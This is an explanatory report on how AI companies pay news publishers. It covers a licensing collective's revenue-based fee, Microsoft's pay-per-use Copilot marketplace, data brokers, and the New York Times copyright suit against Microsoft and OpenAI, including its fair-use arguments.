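The AI company pays a fee that depends on its revenue. "As the revenue scales, the percentage scales," Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, told Digiday. This suggests that a company with higher revenue pays a higher percentage as well as a larger sum. Leeds wouldn't disclose Yahoo's fee, and Yahoo declined an interview.

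Next, the collective deducts its running costs, which it limits to 10 per cent, according to the Japanese trade article *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026). The collective divides the rest based on how the AI product used each publisher's content and whether the answer credited the publisher. In an example that Deck quotes, a publisher whose article an AI product used only to check a fact might receive less than one whose detailed election results appeared in the answer with a credit.

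This method and pay per use can lead to very different payments. In the invented figures below, an AI product pays the collective 10 per cent of its revenue, the collective keeps a tenth of that, and one publisher supplies 1 per cent of all the content used. The example assumes that the product pays the same percentage at every level of revenue and that every use counts equally.

| Product's revenue and use in a year (invented) | Publisher's income from the blanket licence | Publisher's income at 3 cents per use |
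|---|---|---|
| $20 million, 60 million uses | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| $20 million, 120 million uses | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| $40 million, 60 million uses | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| $1 million, 60 million uses | $900 | $18,000 |

The last row shows why a new AI company might prefer the blanket licence. At 3 cents per use, its total bill would be $1.8 million, more than it earns, while the blanket licence would cost $100,000. Leeds likewise said that the model leaves room for new companies and products. But publishers in effect subsidise heavily used products that make little money, such as many free chatbots.

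Microsoft saves money when it counts fewer uses in Copilot. A buyer with a blanket licence pays the same total fee however many uses it reports, so it has no financial reason to undercount or to choose a free page over a licensed one. The publishers compete with each other instead, because a larger share of the fee for one leaves less for the rest.

Disputes are more likely to arise over revenue. Income from an advertisement beside a Scout answer clearly counts as Scout revenue. It is less clear how much revenue to credit to Scout when a user reads an answer and then sees advertisements on Yahoo's finance pages. The same method would be harder to apply to Copilot, because Microsoft sells it partly within larger software subscriptions and would have to decide how much of each subscription's price to credit to Copilot.

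Publishers with unusual material may do better in Microsoft's marketplace than through the collective. Kolar wants prices to reflect the value of an answer, so a magazine's laboratory tests could earn much more per use than a sports score. The collective's rules, as Leeds described them, distinguish between ways of using content but don't account for how rare it is. Boyden advises publishers to license directly if they can get a better deal that way.

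Small publishers can join the collective without negotiating, an option Microsoft has only planned for its marketplace. Boyden said that for the vast majority of publishers, payment from AI companies is now "effectively zero", so they have little to lose. But joining early doesn't guarantee income. According to The Media Copilot, Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing deals, knew of no payments to publishers as of September from ProRata, the AI search company that promises to share its revenue with them.

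The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that collective licensing would fail for training. Nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output, so a collective couldn't link payment to use, and Sag expects the money to go mostly to large rightsholders that already have deals. The tracing objection is much weaker for grounding, because an AI company can record which pages it fetched for an answer. Sag may still be right about who would get the money, because large publishers appear in more answers and would receive most of it even if every use were paid equally.

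### The estimate of 15 to 35 per cent

On the day the collective launched, Mather Economics, a firm that analyses data for publishers, published an estimate that collective licensing could be worth 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. It said the market could be larger than US display advertising within three years.

Mather combined the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers in its analysis, with an economic model that uses scaling laws for training data. These are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict how much an AI model improves with more training text. An economist can use them to estimate how much worse the model would be with less text, and then put a price on the difference.

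Neither Digiday's article nor 久遠's names anyone who commissioned the estimate, and 久遠 calls it Mather's own analysis. The shared publication date suggests that Mather and the collective coordinated, but doesn't show that the collective paid for it. Mather works for publishers, so it has an interest in the result either way.

The estimate is better evidence of what all publishers' text is worth together than of what any one publisher could charge. Suppose an AI company earns $100 million a year and would earn $75 million without any publishers' text. It would pay up to $25 million if all the publishers threatened to withdraw together. It would pay almost nothing if only one did, because it would still have the rest. To show the scale, Sag estimates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, that Meta used to train its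 Llama 3 model.

That reasoning supports collective bargaining rather than a marketplace in which each publisher sells alone. But it concerns training, and Microsoft's marketplace pays for grounding. A report on last night's council vote adds almost nothing to a model's training, but it may supply the whole answer to a question the next morning. Mather's percentages therefore can't be used to predict what publishers will earn when Copilot or Scout uses such a report.

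In April Boyden made an even larger forecast, calling AI licensing a $100 billion opportunity for publishers. If that means $100 billion a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of about $286 billion at the top of Mather's range and $667 billion at the bottom.

### The largest buyers have other ways to buy

The companies that could add most to the marketplace's income already buy directly from its sellers. Davies (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, that Condé Nast had signed a multi-year contract with Meta. People Inc. and USA Today Co. had signed with Meta earlier, so three of the marketplace's seven named publishers now sell to it directly. OpenAI has contracts with several of the seven, and Google is running the trial that Davies and Guaglione revealed in September.

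With the Condé Nast deal, at least one more publisher has secured a big licensing deal since October, when Pete Pachal warned publishers that the queue for such deals "may have stopped moving". A company the size of Meta can afford the lawyers to negotiate directly, and a direct contract lets it avoid relying on a competitor's platform and paying that competitor a technology fee.

Amazon may become a direct rival. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon was about to announce its own marketplace for licensing content to AI companies. According to Publishers Weekly, Amazon's cloud business had circulated slides that grouped the marketplace with its main AI tools, including Bedrock, which gives other companies access to AI models. Amazon said only that it had "nothing specific to share". It is unclear whether the marketplace has opened since. Amazon has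 continued to license content directly from publishers, such as through its usage-based agreement with the British publisher Reach in March.

Smaller AI companies have more use for Microsoft's marketplace. They can't spend months negotiating with each publisher, and existing grounding deals usually require money upfront, as Axios points out. Pay per use would let them start by paying little. But these companies have smaller audiences, so a publisher might need many of them to match what it earns from Meta.

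Microsoft has to compete for these customers too. Brookings counts more than a dozen companies that connect publishers with AI developers, including TollBit, ScalePost and Cloudflare, up from a handful of start-ups in 2024. A small AI company can choose among them, and if each intermediary attracts only a few buyers, none can create much competition among buyers for publishers' work.

### Free pages and data brokers

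An AI company can also choose not to pay any publisher. Many questions have good answers on several sites, and Pachal writes that this pushes the price of most content close to zero.

Crawlers make it easier to avoid paying for pages, because they can copy them even when a site tells them to stay away. Pachal cites a September 2026 report by DataDome, which sells protection against bots. According to the report, traffic from "bad" bots grew by 124 per cent in a year, more than nine times as fast as human traffic, and scraping, the automatic copying of pages, grew by 185 per cent. DataDome benefits from alarming figures, and more attempts don't necessarily mean more successful copies. Still, a publisher that wants to charge for its pages has to block a growing number of attempts to copy them.

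Data brokers such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape the web on a large scale and sell the results. Their customers include AI companies, advertising agencies, investment firms and, Pachal says, even other publishers. An AI developer that buys from a broker doesn't have to negotiate with publishers or run its own crawler. Brokers usually pay nothing to the publishers whose reporting they sell.

Pachal puts this market at about $1 billion, citing a report on the "scraper economy" by Matthew Scott Goldstein, which cites someone else's estimate. Pachal doesn't say who made the original estimate, what year it covers or which companies it counts. The figure might cover the brokers' entire revenue, including what customers pay for search software, or only revenue from reselling pages. It suggests that the trade is substantial, but it is too uncertain to measure what publishers have lost.

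Even a rough figure of that size weakens the argument that AI companies see no value in current web content. They and other businesses are paying for it, and most of the money goes to intermediaries. They are paying partly for convenience, since a broker searches many sites at once and returns clean text. Microsoft's Web IQ offers a similar service and has begun to add licensed publishers. Microsoft could plausibly use it to reach the brokers' customers, but would have to persuade them that permission from publishers, or access to paywalled articles, is worth an additional charge.

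### The dispute over pricing power

Researchers at the Open Markets Institute call the publishers' position a double bind, and the institute doubts that more deals will solve the problem. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, summarizes the institute's report in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026). It says today's decisions about payment, credit, access and valuation could affect publishers' bargaining power for years. A publisher that accepts a poor counting method in a small pilot may find the same method in every later contract. On this view, publishers should try to influence the market's rules as well as the terms of their own deals.

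Publishers are also "negotiating blind", according to Brookings, because they don't know how often AI products use their work or how much money it earns AI companies. The marketplace could help even if Copilot brings in little money. A publisher could learn from Microsoft's reports which of its articles Copilot used most, then ask Meta for more money for them. The reports would cover only Copilot's users, though.

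Microsoft's case for optimism depends on a high volume of transactions. Tim Frank forecast a very large number in April, but he was assuming outside buyers that Microsoft was still trying to recruit. High volume from Copilot alone would increase publishers' income without giving them any more control over the price.

Kelly argues for optimism because licensing income is nearly all profit. News Corp's five-year, $250 million contract with OpenAI brings in about $50 million a year, five times what Microsoft had put into the marketplace by February. That is small compared with News Corp's total revenue, but Kelly argues that the profit from it could exceed the profit of most of the company's publications.

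Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, thinks the rest of the industry has drawn the wrong lesson from that contract. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), he calls the deal good business for News Corp but an exception, and says anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". The two views are compatible, because a company with famous newspapers and experienced lawyers can make a large profit from licensing while most publishers make almost none.

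Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers face the greatest difficulty. The largest publishers have lawyers to negotiate for them, and the smallest mostly want AI products to help people discover them. Medium-sized publishers lack those legal resources, and discovery alone isn't enough for them. They may also have the most to gain from a marketplace with several buyers, because they produce enough to sell but can't easily negotiate with each AI company separately.

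Some publishers could also earn money by finding customers through AI products. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, has an agreement with OpenAI that puts a button for requesting a quote in ChatGPT's answers. When someone looking for a plumber uses it, Yelp gains a potential customer for a business it lists. Kelly expects news publishers to try something similar with subscriptions. A newspaper that gained enough subscribers this way could accept a low price per answer, but one that relies on advertising would still need the AI company to pay for the article.

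## The New York Times lawsuit against Microsoft

Microsoft pays publishers such as People Inc. when Copilot grounds its answers in their articles. The New York Times says that Microsoft used its articles to ground answers and train AI models without permission or payment. The newspaper sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, almost two years before the first publishers joined the marketplace.

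Microsoft can consistently pay some publishers while refusing to pay another. A company can buy something it believes the law would let it use for free, perhaps because the seller keeps it behind a paywall, supplies it in a more convenient form or might otherwise sue. But if Microsoft is wrong about the law, it needs permission for much more of what Copilot reads, and the marketplace's sellers can ask for more money.

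### The claims and Microsoft's defence

According to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), the news organisations accused the two companies of copyright infringement, helping others to infringe, removing copyright information from articles, unfair competition and trademark dilution (damaging a brand). In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead but dismissed the unfair competition claims. He also dismissed the claims that Microsoft had removed copyright information, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

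The Times is suing alongside Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and the publishers of the *New York Daily News* and several regional papers. None of them is among the seven publishers that Microsoft named as marketplace partners. The plaintiffs say OpenAI and Microsoft infringed their rights in 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Just over 6 million of those are Times articles published between 1928 and 2024.

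On 4 September 2026 all sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the important facts aren't in dispute. The publishers want a finding of infringement at five stages, including training, grounding and the answers. For now they are pressing the claims about grounding and answers only against Microsoft, because a dispute over sanctions against OpenAI is unresolved. Stein may therefore decide whether Microsoft needed permission for the kind of use the marketplace pays for.

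In a parallel case brought by book authors, Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) defends training by arguing that it extracts patterns from an enormous amount of text to build a general-purpose tool, and that neither the training nor the tool replaces books. MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft also argues that the news publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding" and have no evidence that its products replace their work.

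In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI argues that it could assume the Times's consent until the paper used robots.txt to block the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT. OpenAI announced in March 2023 how websites could do this, and the Times waited nearly a year to do it. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they had objected in other ways, including through their terms of use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

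If Stein accepts OpenAI's argument, publishers will face more risk in following Kolar's advice to relax their robots.txt files. A publisher that let in an AI crawler before signing a contract might have given the crawler's owner a free licence.

Stein had not ruled by mid-November. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations and individuals, Hendrix (2026) writes in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The Open Markets Institute, which has also criticised Microsoft's marketplace, filed one of the briefs supporting the publishers. A decision on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027 is expected within months, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

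### The documents unsealed in September 2026

On 17 September 2026 the court unsealed a filing in which the publishers quote employees of Microsoft and OpenAI. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called the copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive" (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*). Employees also warned of a "doom loop" (Law360, *'Astonishing Theft'*), which presumably means that AI products take readers from publishers, who then produce less of the writing that AI products need.

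*Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged in testimony that chatbots can give people information without them visiting the source. One lawyer quoted in the article thinks Turley's remark "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Another calls the documents damaging but not decisive, because courts have still found some AI training to be fair use.

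The second view is more convincing. Hecht's remarks embarrass Microsoft, but "theft" is a scientist's moral judgement, and the publishers chose which sentences to quote. Turley's and Nadella's statements help the publishers more because they concern substitution, which the court has to consider. But Microsoft can agree with everything Nadella said and still argue that the chatbot gave people facts, which no publisher owns.

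### The Justice Department's statement

The US government supports OpenAI on training. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September, argues that copying articles to build a model has a completely different purpose from publishing them for readers. It compares training to the way Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, which didn't mean she owed him money for everything she wrote afterwards.

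The department also makes the policy argument that if AI companies had to pay for training text, perhaps only the largest could afford to, and most of the money would go to old media companies with big archives. The department says its interest is American dominance in AI, and Stein doesn't have to follow its advice.

The department's support is limited. It accepts that an AI answer may not be fair use if it "reconstructs and disseminates an original copyrighted work", and says courts should judge such answers separately from training. It doesn't discuss grounding, but it says in a footnote that publishers can sell AI companies access to "real-time, pay-walled, proprietary" material whether or not training is fair use. That arrangement closely resembles Microsoft's marketplace, although the department doesn't name it.

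### Fair use and harm to the market

US law tells judges to weigh four factors together when they decide whether copying is fair:

- **Purpose.** Copying is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
- **Type of work.** The law protects a novel more strongly than a list of sports results.
- **Amount.** Copying a sentence is easier to defend than copying a whole article, though courts also consider how much of the copy the public can see.
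- **Market harm.** The judge considers how the copying affects the market for the work and its value.

The first and fourth usually matter most. In this case the publishers claim three kinds of market harm.

One kind of harm is direct substitution. If a parent asks an AI assistant which two primary schools are closing, and it reproduces most of the local paper's story, the answer substitutes for the story. If the assistant only names the schools, the paper may still lose the visit, but that loss probably doesn't count, because copyright protects the paper's wording and not the fact of the closures. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Stein, took this approach in 2015 when it allowed Google to show short extracts from scanned books.

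This distinction is a serious problem for the publishers, because much of what people want from Copilot is facts. The publishers can reply that Copilot has to copy an article before it can extract the facts, and that this copy needs permission even if no reader sees it. OpenAI argues that copying a page to extract facts is fair use.

The evidence of substitution is also mixed. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. An economist hired by OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT visited the publishers' sites no less than before. However, Microsoft's own click-through figures for its AI chat product suggest substitution. Both sets of results could be right if people used chatbots mostly for questions they wouldn't have taken to a news site. The publishers argue that Microsoft and OpenAI have to prove the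 absence of harm, so uncertainty should count against the companies.

A second kind of harm is market dilution, in which AI-written articles flood the market without copying any particular article. The publishers calculate that OpenAI's models could write a million 500-word articles for about $6,800. The Justice Department rejects this theory, arguing that copyright doesn't protect a writer from competitors whose work isn't substantially similar to the writer's own.

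The third kind is lost licensing income, and this is where Microsoft's marketplace could matter.

### The argument from the licensing market

If AI companies pay some publishers for their articles, a company that uses another publisher's articles without paying deprives that publisher of a fee. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that license their work, said, "The defendants' own conduct establishes that the content has a market price." Abu-Fadel adds that Microsoft and OpenAI priced and exchanged content between themselves.

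An obvious objection is that this reasoning is circular. If a magazine would have charged Microsoft $5,000 to ground answers in its archive, the unpaid fee is a loss only if Microsoft needed a licence, which is the question the court has to answer. If grounding is fair use, Microsoft never owed the magazine anything. The same reasoning would let any copyright owner defeat fair use by naming a price.

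The Second Circuit addressed this problem in 1994, in a case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who photocopied journal articles. Publishers had already set up an organisation that sold photocopying licences, and the court counted the fees they had lost as harm. To avoid circularity, it counted only losses in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It also said that unpaid copying looks less fair when there is an easy way to pay. By that reasoning, Microsoft's marketplace helps the publishers, because Microsoft itself has built a way to pay for grounding.

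The same court narrowed the rule in 2014, in a case about libraries that scanned books to make them searchable. It held that lost licence fees count only when the new use substitutes for the original. A working marketplace can therefore show that publishers could have charged for grounding, but not that Copilot's answers substitute for their articles. The publishers need other evidence of substitution, such as Turley's messages and Microsoft's click-through measurements.

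Microsoft could also argue that its payments are at least partly for access to paywalled articles and the convenience of a clean feed, so the price doesn't show what copyright permission alone is worth. This argument is stronger for a paywalled magazine than for a site such as Allrecipes, whose pages anyone can open.

Another valid objection is that a market for grounding doesn't prove there is one for training. Copilot's payments for this morning's news are weak evidence of the price of a 1981 archive in a training set. But the publishers have better evidence of a market for training. OpenAI licensed part of The Associated Press's archive in July 2023, five months before the Times sued. The Times' agreement with Amazon, announced in May 2025, allows Amazon to train its models on Times articles. In the parallel case, the Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs argue that OpenAI and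 Microsoft have licensed books too.

There is no public sign that either side has relied on Microsoft's marketplace in its arguments. PPC Land's detailed account of the September motions mentions a licensing market that other AI developers have entered, but not Microsoft's own. The many redacted passages or the 56 outside briefs could still mention it. The publishers have good reason to cite the marketplace, especially to support their grounding claims against Microsoft.

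### What courts have decided about lost licence fees

American judges disagreed about how to treat lost licensing income in three AI cases in 2025. In February, a federal court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal research service to train a competing search tool. The judge rejected Ross's fair use defense, counting harm to a potential market for AI training data against it. The ruling covered 2,243 of Thomson Reuters' case summaries, according to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. Ross appealed.

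In June, however, two judges in California declined to count lost licence fees as harm to authors. In a case against the AI company Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to a market for licensing their books as training material. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument about lost fees as circular. Both judges found that the training at issue was fair use.

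The California decisions are less favourable to AI companies than that result suggests. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Chhabria thought that market dilution would often defeat fair use, and that AI developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". Meta won largely because the authors presented so little evidence of dilution, a mistake the Times is trying to avoid.

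Microsoft and OpenAI were still relying on the two California rulings in September 2026. None of the three rulings binds Stein, who must follow the Second Circuit and the Supreme Court. All three also concerned training, so they offer limited guidance on whether Microsoft must pay for grounding.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It told the court that training is probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. A ruling along those lines would greatly help the marketplace. AI companies would not be legally required to pay for training, but they would need permission before their products reproduced current articles, and Microsoft already has a system for selling that permission.

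Even if both training and grounding are fair use, a publisher could still charge for articles that AI companies can't reach without its help, as Microsoft's pilot publishers do. PPC Land's prediction that publishers would lose their bargaining position altogether therefore goes too far. But publishers whose pages are free to read would have much less to sell, unless they could block crawlers effectively.

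### Marketplace publishers suing other AI companies

Condé Nast, Business Insider and Vox Media, all named partners in Microsoft's marketplace, are also among the publishers that sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025. The publishers accuse Cohere of copying articles for training and grounding, and of attributing invented articles to them.

In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, who sits in the same Manhattan court as Stein, refused to dismiss the publishers' claim that Cohere's summaries infringe their copyright even when the wording differs. Seven months earlier, Stein had dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting that ChatGPT's summaries were unlawful abridgements. The rulings may differ because of how closely the summaries followed the original articles, since a short list of facts is much easier to defend than a paragraph-by-paragraph retelling. This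 matters to the marketplace because Copilot summarizes licensed articles, and AI companies have more reason to buy licenses if close summaries need permission.

Microsoft has published none of its marketplace contracts, so it is not publicly known whether joining affects a publisher's claims over past copying. A licence normally permits specified uses from a certain date and does not affect earlier claims, unless the publisher also signs a release giving them up. Microsoft would have an interest in asking for a release. A publisher that keeps its claims can still lose them by waiting too long, because US copyright law generally allows three years to sue.

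Past claims could be worth far more than the marketplace has paid so far. A copyright owner who chooses a fixed award normally gets at least $750 for each infringed work, and the Times wants the court to count each article as a separate work. If all 6,030,928 of its articles qualified, the minimum would be about $4.5 billion. If the court counted each daily issue from 1928 to 2024 as one work, the minimum would be about $27 million. Many articles may not qualify, and the Times gets nothing for articles whose copying was fair use. But even the lower figure is more than twice the $10 million that Microsoft had put into the marketplace by February 2026.
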